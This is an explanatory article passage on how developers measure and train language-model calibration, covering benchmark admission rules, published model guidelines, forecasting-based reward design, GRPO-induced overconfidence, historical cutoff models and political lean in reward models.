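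Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, applies a similar filter to much harder questions, written by specialists in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Each question must be unambiguous and have a known answer that is easy to check, and the rules bar open-ended questions and matters of interpretation. Difficulty therefore doesn't mean that experts disagree, since a question that almost no one can answer may still have an answer that its author can prove.

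The claim about aspartame and cancer could not qualify for either test. But a trainer could write a SimpleQA question asking for the month and year in which the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic, because "July 2023" is a single answer that won't change. The admission rules allow questions about what an official body announced, but not about whether it was right.

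### What a good calibration score leaves open

Wei and colleagues measured calibration on SimpleQA by asking models to state their confidence in each answer, and by asking each question 100 times to see how often the model gave its most common answer. Models consistently overstated their confidence. How often a model repeated an answer was a better guide to whether it was correct. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the best calibrated of the models, an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being correct.

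Some of the overconfidence may come from how OpenAI chose the questions. Trainers could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong, which lowers the models' accuracy without necessarily lowering their confidence. Humanity's Last Exam also selected questions that leading models got wrong. Calibration on both tests may therefore look worse than it would on ordinary settled questions.

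Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of calibration on contested questions, because the uncertainty is of a different kind. One SimpleQA question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The answer, Michio Sugeno, is on the web, so a model that is unsure doesn't remember it, and to be calibrated it has to notice that gap in its memory. On aspartame, a model could remember every study and still have good reason to be unsure, because the evidence conflicts and has to be weighed. Giving the same answer about aspartame 100 times may also mean something different, since the model may only have learned which view is most common in its training text.

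Suppose a model answers 95% of settled questions and 60% of contested ones correctly, but can't tell the two kinds apart. If a developer calibrates it on a test with only settled questions, it will learn to state 95% confidence every time and will get a perfect calibration score. But if 40% of users' questions are contested, only 81% of its answers to users will be correct. The test can't detect this 14-point gap between confidence and accuracy because its admission rules excluded the contested questions.

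SimpleQA also lets a model decline to answer, so the model can do some of the sorting itself. Wei and colleagues suggest a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −p for a wrong one. This creates a cutoff like the annotators' acceptance threshold, because answering raises the expected score only if the model's credence is above p/(1 + p), or 90% for a penalty of 9 points. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of penalty is somewhat arbitrary. A model trained on this score would learn to decline most contested questions, even when "about 20% likely" would be more useful to the person asking.

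### Written rules on truth and uncertainty

Developers also publish general rules for how their models should answer, and these cover questions that the tests leave out. The most explicit rules on official verdicts are in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues first published in January 2026. It describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. In the version online in June 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to keep its uncertainty calibrated to the evidence, even when the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". The company also wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and counts giving a vague answer to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

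Anthropic has a different default for political and social topics, where Claude should try to represent multiple perspectives if "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, while remaining factually accurate. Part of Anthropic's reasoning is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. This is a good reason to describe several views, since millions of people might otherwise get the same probability from the same source. But users then don't learn how likely the model thinks each view is.

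The two rules could lead to different answers on aspartame. The first favours giving a probability if the question is scientific, and the second favours describing both sides if it has become a political fight over food regulation. Anthropic doesn't name a body or set a level of agreement that would establish consensus, which is consistent with its general preference for good judgment over strict rules. But Anthropic also notes that clear rules make violations easier to identify. Without a rule for consensus, an outsider can't easily tell whether Claude has misjudged a question or just judged it differently than they would.

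OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, and models should be open about what they know and don't know (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style but kept a firmer rule that models should address questions objectively (Infobae, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses the user wants to hear it.

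Some of the Model Spec's rules are easier to override than others. A user has to override a "user-level" rule explicitly, while context alone can override a "guideline", as the blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. In the February 2025 edition, objectivity was a user-level rule and expressing uncertainty was only a guideline, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. So a model needed an explicit request before it could slant an answer, but a hint that the user wanted something short and firm might have been enough for it to leave out its doubts.

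One of the new examples in the Model Spec illustrates objectivity. A user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision that limits how far courts defer to government agencies. In the good answer, the model reports that supporters see the decision as a check on agency power and that critics expect it to weaken expert regulation and create more litigation. In the bad answer, the model adopts the critics' view without being asked. Whether the decision will create more litigation is a factual question that someone could eventually answer by counting cases, but the good answer presents the prediction as one side's opinion and gives no probability. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases, and this one doesn't show when a model should go beyond reporting both sides and estimate who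 is right.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two conditions for language models bought by federal agencies. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them not to favour what the order calls ideological dogmas. A December 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to write both conditions into their contracts and to ask vendors for documentation, such as a description of the model and a way for users to report answers that break the rules.

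The order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it associates with ideological dogma. Some claims about these concepts are value judgments, but others are empirical, such as the claim that employers call back fewer applicants with certain names. A vendor that wants to keep a government contract has a reason to treat the empirical claims cautiously, or to leave them out of training, whatever the evidence for them.

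### Whose verdict closes the question?

None of these rules gives much help to someone labelling the aspartame claim. Under Anthropic's, the verdicts of the cancer agency and the food regulator are only evidence, and the labeller or model must decide how much weight each deserves. Under OpenAI's, a model should be objective and open about what it doesn't know, which rules out an answer slanted to please the user but allows both 5% and 30%. The executive order comes closest to an instruction, because it requires the model to acknowledge uncertainty if the agencies' verdicts count as reliable and contradictory. But someone still has to decide whether the verdicts contradict each other, and the order doesn't specify how much uncertainty is enough.

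Two labellers could follow the same rule and reach different probabilities. One might find the FDA's criticism of the studies convincing and put the claim at 5%, while the other gives more weight to the cancer agency and puts it at 30%. The rules affect how a model should express its conclusion more than which conclusion it should reach, so the probability depends on who writes the label.

A developer could instead tell labellers to follow a named regulator. The answer key would then be public and easy to check, and labellers with little training in toxicology would not have to overrule experts. But a regulator's verdict is usually a decision about what to allow, which depends on how bad each kind of error would be as well as how likely the regulator thinks harm is. If the committee leaves the daily limit for aspartame unchanged, it may still think there is some chance of harm, but a hard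 label of "false" would train the model as if the chance were zero. Regulators also disagree with one another and change their minds. Anthropic's rule lets a model depart from an official verdict that has gone beyond the evidence or fallen behind it, but this makes the model's probability harder to audit.

### What developers measure instead

No major developer seems to have published calibration results for contested questions. OpenAI's test suite, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), is among the closest, but it measures how well models follow the Model Spec. A model can follow a rule to be objective and admit uncertainty while giving a probability that is too high or too low, and the rule contains no number to check the probability against.

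OpenAI and Anthropic also published tests of political bias in late 2025. Anthropic's test gives a model matched requests from opposite political sides and checks whether it handles them equally well, for example by arguing both cases with the same care. The test can show that a model favours one side, but not whether its probabilities are right. A model that gave 50% to every contested claim would treat both sides identically, but its probabilities would be 30 points too high on average if only one in five of those claims were true.

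## Training on questions that did resolve

The Ukrainian parliament's vote settled who became prime minister of Ukraine in July 2025, so no annotator had to judge the answer. A developer can train a model to give probabilities for events like this one and score them against what happened. This method avoids annotators and their acceptance thresholds, but it helps with questions that no event will settle only if the model's skill at giving accurate probabilities carries over to them.

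### Making an answer key from the news

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces OpenForesight, a training set built from 248,321 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. A language model wrote three forecasting questions about each article, each with a resolution date, a source that would settle it, and a short answer copied from the article. In one example, the question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, the source is the parliament's announcement, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. A second model then checked the questions, and most were discarded.

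| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| First model writes three questions per article | 744,963 |
| Second model checks that each question is valid | 295,274 |
| Second model keeps the best question per article | 157,260 |
| Second model and a text search remove questions that reveal the answer | 150,500 |
| Researchers drop numerical answers | 62,279 |
| Researchers drop questions that resolved before 2024 | 52,183 |

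The validity check rejected 60% of the questions, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the question in favour of the proposed answer. Many of the rejected questions were probably badly written ones about ordinary events. But a contested question, such as "Does raising the minimum wage reduce employment?", can't pass the check, because no news article could settle it. Dropping numerical answers also removes every question about the size of an effect, such as how many deaths a mask mandate would have prevented. About 45% of the remaining answers are names of people, and another 20% are places.

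Developers have good reason to filter training questions strictly. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because many questions gave away their answers. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 from which they had removed only the giveaways.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used yes-or-no questions instead. Its system picks a date, writes a question from news published before it, and shows the model being trained only that earlier news. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, resolves each question by reading later news, and the system discards any it can't resolve with high confidence. The resulting 5,120 training questions therefore also exclude contested ones.

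Both methods improved forecasts of events. Chandak and colleagues found that, after training, a model with 8 billion parameters scored better on 302 new questions than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about fifteen times its size. Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 293 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. Its calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10, and its Brier score fell from 0.247, barely better than saying 50% every time, to 0.179. Turtel and colleagues work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company with its own platform for generating such training data.

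### A reward for honest probabilities

Both groups trained their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the highly rewarded ones. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knew, and expressing doubt doesn't increase the reward.

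Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

R = C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A correct answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one at 80% costs 0.64. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

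The model does best by stating q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². It therefore also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

The first C in the formula keeps a model from avoiding the penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. If the reward were only the Brier penalty, that answer would lose nothing, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average. With C included, the honest answer earns 0.36 on average and the deliberately wrong one earns nothing. Damani and colleagues warn that replacing the Brier penalty with the log score can make deliberate errors the better choice again, because the log score's losses have no limit. At a 50% chance of being right, the average reward for an honest answer would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the zero for a deliberate error. Turtel and colleagues could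 use the log score safely because their model gives only the probability of a stated event and doesn't choose an answer.

Chandak and colleagues added a second C to the reward from Damani and colleagues. On a hard question where the best guess has a 5% chance of being right, the original reward averages only 0.0025, so the model learns little from guessing. With that reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. The extra C raised the average reward for such a guess to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The second C doesn't depend on q, so the model still gets the highest average reward by reporting its true confidence.

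### How a training shortcut causes overconfidence

A reward that favours honesty can still produce an overconfident model if the training algorithm distorts it. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides the differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that this division can ruin calibration.

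They invented 20 categories of yes-or-no question, each with its own random rate of "yes" answers, and trained a very simple model to state the rate. With the division, the model answered 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category below it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained an ordinary language model to predict the results of real gene experiments, and the errors were 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same either way, because going from 70% to 99% doesn't change which answer the model rates as more likely.

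Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, give a formula for the probability that the distorted training aims at, and it can be worked through by hand. Suppose that an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's sampled forecasts all lie close to 70%. With a Brier reward, a slightly higher forecast gains an amount proportional to 0.3 if the event happens and loses an amount proportional to 0.7 if it doesn't. The rewards are therefore more spread out when the event doesn't happen, and dividing by the spread shrinks the correction from those cases more. When the sampled group is large, the training aims at

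(0.7/0.3) / (0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7) = 84%.

Once the forecasts reach 84%, the same calculation gives a new target of 93%, and the target keeps rising. For an event with a 30% chance, the forecasts fall towards zero in the same way.

Ye and colleagues prove that with more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another. In their experiments, the division made the probabilities too extreme. When they trained a model on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a betting site, the division worsened the model's probabilities but left its accuracy about the same.

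Chandak et al. and Turtel et al. both left out the division. A developer who kept it and checked only accuracy would miss the problem, but could find it with a calibration test on resolved questions. No such test is available for contested questions, so a developer has to catch this kind of error on resolved questions first.

### Does calibration carry over?

Training a model on resolved questions helps with contested ones only if its skill at turning evidence into accurate probabilities carries over. Researchers have tested whether calibration carries over to several kinds of new question.

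| Trained on | Tested on | Result on the test | Contested questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about short texts (Damani and colleagues) | Six sets of trivia, exam, common-sense and maths questions | Calibration error fell from 0.40 to 0.21 | No |
| Maths problems (Damani and colleagues) | Five sets of trivia, exam, common-sense and text questions | Calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.25 | No |
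| Yes-or-no questions from news (Turtel and colleagues) | 293 resolved Metaculus questions | Calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10 | No |
| OpenForesight (Chandak and colleagues) | SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | Calibration improved on all three | No |
| OpenForesight (Chandak and colleagues) | Forecasts of events up to 2028 | Probabilities fit together better overall | No, but unresolved |
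| Polymarket events (Ye and colleagues) | 343 resolved questions from the FutureX forecasting test | Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528 | No |

Every test showed some improvement, so a model learns something about confidence that applies outside its training questions. But none of the tests included contested questions. The trivia and exam questions all have accepted answers, and OpenAI's rules for SimpleQA exclude questions open to dispute.

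The improvement also shrinks as the questions become less familiar. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on short texts had a calibration error of 0.03 on new questions of the same kind but 0.21 on the six other sets, so its confidence on those sets was off by 21 percentage points on average. They acknowledge that the error on unfamiliar questions is often high, and that the trained model may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. The model from Turtel and colleagues also did better on questions from their own system, with an error of 0.06, than on questions people wrote for Metaculus.

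The forecasts up to 2028 are the only unresolved questions in the table, and they are unresolved only because the events haven't happened yet. Without outcomes, Chandak and colleagues could check only whether the model's probabilities were consistent with one another. Their appendix reports that consistency improved overall by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, though the main text says 44% and 19%. But the model's probabilities for a claim and its negation became less consistent, by 46% and 37% on the two measures.

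Even a change of format can stop the skill from carrying over, and contested questions differ from news events in much more than format. Chandak and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 20,000 open-ended news questions and another on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. On new open-ended questions, where a higher score is better, the untrained model scored −0.009, the copy trained on open-ended questions scored 0.086, and the copy trained on yes-or-no questions scored 0.004. Training only on open-ended questions didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts either.

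The short-text experiment comes closest to questions that stay unresolved because evidence is missing. Each question comes with a set of paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts, and Damani and colleagues removed one or both of those two from two-thirds of the examples. The model had to lower its confidence when evidence was missing, as a historian must when asked who fired the first shot at Lexington. But the people who wrote the answer key had the missing paragraphs, whereas the evidence about Lexington is unavailable to everyone. The experiment also doesn't cover questions on which experts read the same studies and disagree about what they show.

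### What a forecasting model may be learning

A model can become better calibrated on news events by weighing evidence better or by learning how often certain types of events happen. Only the first would help much on contested questions.

Ye and colleagues ran an experiment that partly separates the two. When they gave the same news articles to their trained model and the untrained original, the trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. When neither model saw any articles, the trained model was still better by 0.035, so more than half of its advantage didn't depend on reading evidence. That part may reflect a better sense of which outcomes are common, or just more cautious probabilities.

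Knowing what is common helps a model answer news questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues generated 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, and only 29% of them resolved "yes", similar to the rate of about 30% on Metaculus. Bosse and colleagues also noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve "no". A model trained on many such questions could become well calibrated by leaning towards "no".

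That habit would be harmful on contested claims, because which side of a dispute is the "yes" side depends only on the wording. A model that leans towards "no" might give 30% to "raising the minimum wage reduces employment" and 30% to "raising the minimum wage does not reduce employment", though exactly one is true of any given increase. The habit could explain the worse results on negation, although Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

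*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field and lists calibration on questions unlike the training data as an open problem. It covers only predictions that can later be checked against an outcome, and excludes estimates of what caused past events. That limit is sensible for a survey of forecasting, but many contested questions are about causes.

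### Where human judgment comes back in

Using events as the answer key removes annotators' opinions about each claim. But someone still has to choose the questions, word them, and decide how they came out.

The sources of training questions determine what kinds of uncertainty a model learns to handle, though they don't directly raise or lower its probability for any particular claim. Forbes supplied 44% of the articles behind OpenForesight and the Hindustan Times another 32%, partly because some large news agencies don't allow scraping. Chandak and colleagues note that all the main prediction markets have too many questions about US politics, and that each adds a specialty, such as cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket and sport on Kalshi.

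Wording matters more, because a writer can make a contested question resolvable by changing what it asks. Bosse and colleagues' system asked whether the US Food and Drug Administration would approve reproxalap, a drug for dry eyes, by the end of 2025. That question has a clear answer, but the answer depends on the agency's standards and timetable as well as on whether the drug works. A developer could likewise replace the claim that aspartame causes cancer with "Will the International Agency for Research on Cancer raise its classification of aspartame by 2030?" A perfectly calibrated answer of 5% would be a forecast of the agency's behaviour. A user who took it as the chance that aspartame causes cancer would be ignoring the agency's threshold for accepting that claim.

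Resolving the questions also takes judgment. Bosse and colleagues note that even professionally written questions on forecasting platforms often end up disputed or annulled, meaning cancelled without an answer. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. Bosse and colleagues' own system keeps a question only if AI checkers give it the top rating for quality, clarity and ease of resolution. When forecasting experts reviewed 149 of the questions, they still rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

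Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, resolved the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties. The three copies disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions. An expert then checked a random 100, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four errors. Two questions had the wrong answer, and two should have been annulled, meaning left without an answer. In total, three of the 100 needed annulling. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 3.9% of their questions need annulling (plausible range 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the system resolves about 4.9% wrongly (1.6% to 9.8%). These estimates are slightly above the raw rates of 3% and 4% because of the statistical method.

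The system annulled only five of the 1,499 questions, or 0.3%. If the 3.9% estimate is right, about 58 should have been annulled, so some fifty questions with no valid answer received a "yes" or a "no" anyway. The Gemini copies alone would have annulled none, like the annotators who must mark every claim true or false.

One question shows how the amount of proof a resolver requires can decide the outcome. It asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from its road-safety grant programme, Safe Streets and Roads for All, on its website between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The resolvers looked in the second half of January 2026, when the live website was no longer proof of what it had listed in December. Gemini 3 Pro saw a "last updated" date within the period and resolved the question without checking further. Opus 4.5, depending on its instructions, either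 concluded that nobody could verify the answer or used archived copies of the page from the right dates. The two models, or the two sets of instructions, could therefore have produced different answer keys.

Turtel and colleagues argue that their resolver's mistakes only add noise, because the resolver never sees the forecasts and so can't favour them. But the mistakes could still be mostly in one direction. Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro wrongly concluded that the US Treasury had not added at least five names to a sanctions list, because a web search turned up no report of it. A resolver that overlooked events and never invented any would teach a model probabilities that are too low, as annotators who miss true claims do. The expert's check found one mistake in each direction, too few to show whether the system favours either.

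Politics can also leave a question without an answer. One of the three questions that had to be annulled depended on official data that the US government stopped collecting during a shutdown.

### Testing models on old controversies

Past disputes that have since been settled would be a better match for today's contested questions. In 1930, geologists disagreed about whether continents move, and the evidence that persuaded nearly all of them came in the 1960s. A researcher could train a model only on text written before 1930, ask it for the probability that continents move, and do the same for many other disputes of the time. Comparing the model's answers with what scientists later established would measure its calibration on questions that were still contested when its training text ended.

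Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out. The test requires a model that has never seen later text, and several now exist. Talkie, one of the largest, has 13 billion parameters and a 1930 cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published between 1700 and 1913. Other researchers have trained models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. One with a 2000 cutoff could give a probability that the Higgs boson exists, which physicists confirmed in 2012.

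Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. Old books reach the training set through modern libraries, which add stamps, catalogue entries and sometimes web addresses. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie can name the US president of 1936 despite its cutoff. If a few pages about moving continents had slipped in the same way, the model would appear to have good judgment when it had only read the answer. Luo and colleagues checked their own model on 2,344 historical events and found that it gave lower probability to descriptions of events after the cutoff, while a modern model showed little change. Neither this test nor their test of general ability measures how the model handles the controversies of 1913.

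These models are also weak. On a set of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM answered 43% correctly and Talkie 56%, while a modern model with 4 billion parameters got 77%. Part of the gap may come from the modern language and ideas in the questions, but a poor result on old controversies could still mean only that the model had understood little of what it read. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930 and found none fully persuasive. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probabilities they gave to the possible answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models at writing answers freely. A test on old controversies should probably use the probabilities the model gives to the words "yes" and "no" instead of asking it to state a percentage.

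The choice of controversies could bias the result even with a perfect model. Suppose that experts in 1930 were divided on 100 questions, that the model gives the majority view an 80% probability each time, and that the majority was right on 80 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated, but people remember the disputes in which the majority was wrong. If a researcher includes all 20 of those and only 20 of the others, the majority will be right just half the time, and the model will look overconfident by 30 percentage points.

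A researcher could avoid this by taking the questions from books and journals of the time, before looking up how any of them came out. But disputes end more often in some subjects than in others. New instruments and experiments settled many arguments in physics, geology and medicine, but economists still disagree, as they did in 1913, about whether tariffs helped nineteenth-century economies grow. A test on settled controversies would therefore consist mostly of natural science, while many of the contested questions people ask today are about policy. The researcher could keep the unsettled disputes and report a range of possible scores, as with the ten claims at 70%, but the range would be widest for subjects in which disputes seldom end.

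## Annotators, fact-checkers and AI graders as the answer key

Events over the next year will not settle most contested questions, so a developer who wants labels for them usually has to pay for judgments. Annotators from an online marketplace, professional fact-checkers or another AI model can all judge, for example, whether aspartame causes cancer. The probability that the trained model gives a user depends on those judgments and on the several training steps that follow.

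### From a paid judgment to a probability

The developer starts by writing an instruction. Annotators sometimes mark single claims true or false, but they often compare answers instead. A language model writes two or more replies to a question, and the annotator ranks them under an instruction such as "prefer the more truthful answer". The rankings then train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out the usual method, the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is

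P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer the answer "Aspartame probably doesn't cause cancer" to "Aspartame probably causes cancer". The formula gives 75% when the first answer's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more common. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result as

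new probability of an answer = (1/Z) × old probability × e^(β × score),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a larger β lets training move the model further from where it started. A gap of ln 3 multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by 3^β. For annotators who split 75–25, the trained model would give the reassuring answer this often:

| Before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 3 |
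|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 96% |
| 20% | 43% | 87% |

Only one cell matches the annotators' rate. Training directly on true-or-false labels would reproduce that rate, but this method's result also depends on the original model and on β, which developers choose for reasons unrelated to aspartame. Each user sees one answer, so if the model gives the same verdict 96% of the time, nearly every user gets that verdict, with no sign that a quarter of the annotators disagreed.

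If the candidate answers state probabilities, such as "about 20% likely" and "about 60% likely", the annotators have no outcome to check them against and will probably prefer whichever answer is closer to their own view.

### A political lean from plain facts

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that a reward model can show a political lean even when it is trained only on statements that nobody disputes. A developer might train a model this way to limit the influence of annotators' opinions.

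Fulay and colleagues used four sets of true and false statements. TruthfulQA has questions that tempt a model to repeat a misconception, such as what happens if you say "Bloody Mary" three times to a mirror. FEVER has statements about people and things, based on Wikipedia, and SciQ has science questions. They made the fourth set by asking GPT-4 and Gemini for 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods, for example that the British Museum is in London and that the Danube is the longest river in Africa. They searched all four sets for political content, found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, and removed it.

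They then paired true statements with false ones and trained reward models to score the true ones higher. They started from three open Pythia models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and ran each combination of model and dataset five times on different splits of the data.

To measure lean, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. One pair contrasts "Paid family leave should be mandated by law to support working parents" with a statement that employers should decide. A reward model counted as left-leaning if it gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score. Eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset leaned left, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models, which other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left. The larger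 ones leaned more, although they differed in training data and method as well as size.

Fulay and colleagues estimated the lean by topic using a regression with a baseline and an adjustment for each topic. The figures below, for eight of the fifteen topics, are the sum of the two, which is the usual way to read such a regression. A negative number means the left-leaning statement scored higher.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
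|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Baseline | −0.52 | −0.05 |

Reward scores have no natural unit, so the columns are hard to compare. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.05 means roughly that the model prefers the left-leaning statement 51% of the time, and the gap of 0.23 on labor unions means 56%. For the models trained on human preferences, the baseline corresponds to 63% and climate change to 80%. The lean from training on facts is therefore consistent but small on average. Reinforcement learning can enlarge it, since a gap of 0.05 with β = 10 moves a model from 50% to 62%.

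Most of the test statements are about what the government should do, for example that it should make paid leave mandatory, and calibration doesn't apply to those opinions. Some contain a factual claim, such as that a universal basic income discourages work. A political lean on such claims would shift the probabilities a model gives to contested questions, but Fulay and colleagues didn't separately score the statements that contain them.

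### Four explanations for the lean

Fulay and colleagues looked for the cause but did not determine it. At least four explanations fit part of the evidence, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Test that would single it out |
|---|---|
| The labels are slanted | Train only on arithmetic and physics and see whether the lean disappears |
| The model learned a style that goes with truth | Rewrite both sides' statements in one style and see whether the lean disappears |
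| The model learned associations in pretraining | Keep the labels, change the base model, and see whether the lean changes |
| The facts favour one side on some topics | Use settled claims that are awkward for each side and see whether the model gets both kinds right |

Slanted labels could not have had much effect, because Fulay and colleagues had removed the political items, few of which took a side anyway. One exception was a question about the main cause of recent global warming, with the answer "human actions". However, they found these items using a list of political topics, and they acknowledge that their idea of what is political is Western and especially American.

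To test for style, they trained a simple model that looks only at sequences of up to three words. It showed the same lean as the larger models on the generated facts but not on the other three sets, so style may explain the lean on the generated facts. The simple model could still have missed subtler cues. The false statements in FEVER are often blunt denials, such as "Usain Bolt is incapable of competing in sports", and some right-leaning test statements are also about limits, such as minimizing government investment in public transport. A large model might connect the two by tone even when they share no words.

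Independent evidence suggests that reward models confuse style with truth. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects reward models for cues such as formatting by adjusting the neurons that encode them. Language models trained with the corrected reward models did better on TruthfulQA in three of four settings.

The test statements may also differ in how clearly they show their political leaning. When Fulay and colleagues asked a small Gemma model to classify them, it gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 81% of being liberal and the right-leaning ones 65% of being conservative. If GPT-3.5 Turbo expresses left-wing positions more clearly than right-wing ones, some of the gap in scores comes from how the statements were written.

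The facts themselves could plausibly explain the political lean on climate change, where one side's politicians have more often disputed the scientific consensus. They can't explain all of the lean, because the reward models trained on facts leaned furthest left on labor unions, and many statements about unions express values that no fact can confirm. Researchers could use settled claims to test how much of the lean reflects good evidence, since a truthful model would accept claims that embarrass the left as readily as those that embarrass the right. On contested claims, they have no answer key to distinguish a lean from a correct reading of the evidence.

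### What reward models inherit

A reward model is usually built from a language model, so it may keep associations from the language model's original training text. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who wasn't involved in the work by Fulay and colleagues, told MIT News that language models learn entangled representations, so training for one task can bring out unexpected biases.

Christian and colleagues tested whether reward models inherit values from the language models they are built on. They asked ten leading reward models, built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work, Christian and others had found that a Gemma-based model scored "Love" highest while a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest, though the same developer had trained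 both on the same preferences. On 27 positively worded questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. On 27 negatively worded questions, such as one about the worst thing ever, the rankings reversed, so both sets of answers point to the same values. The same difference appeared in the underlying language models before any reward training.

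Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Overcoming most of the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs of ranked answers in these experiments. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after that many pairs. A large gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 rankings, although that training method may preserve more of the original model.

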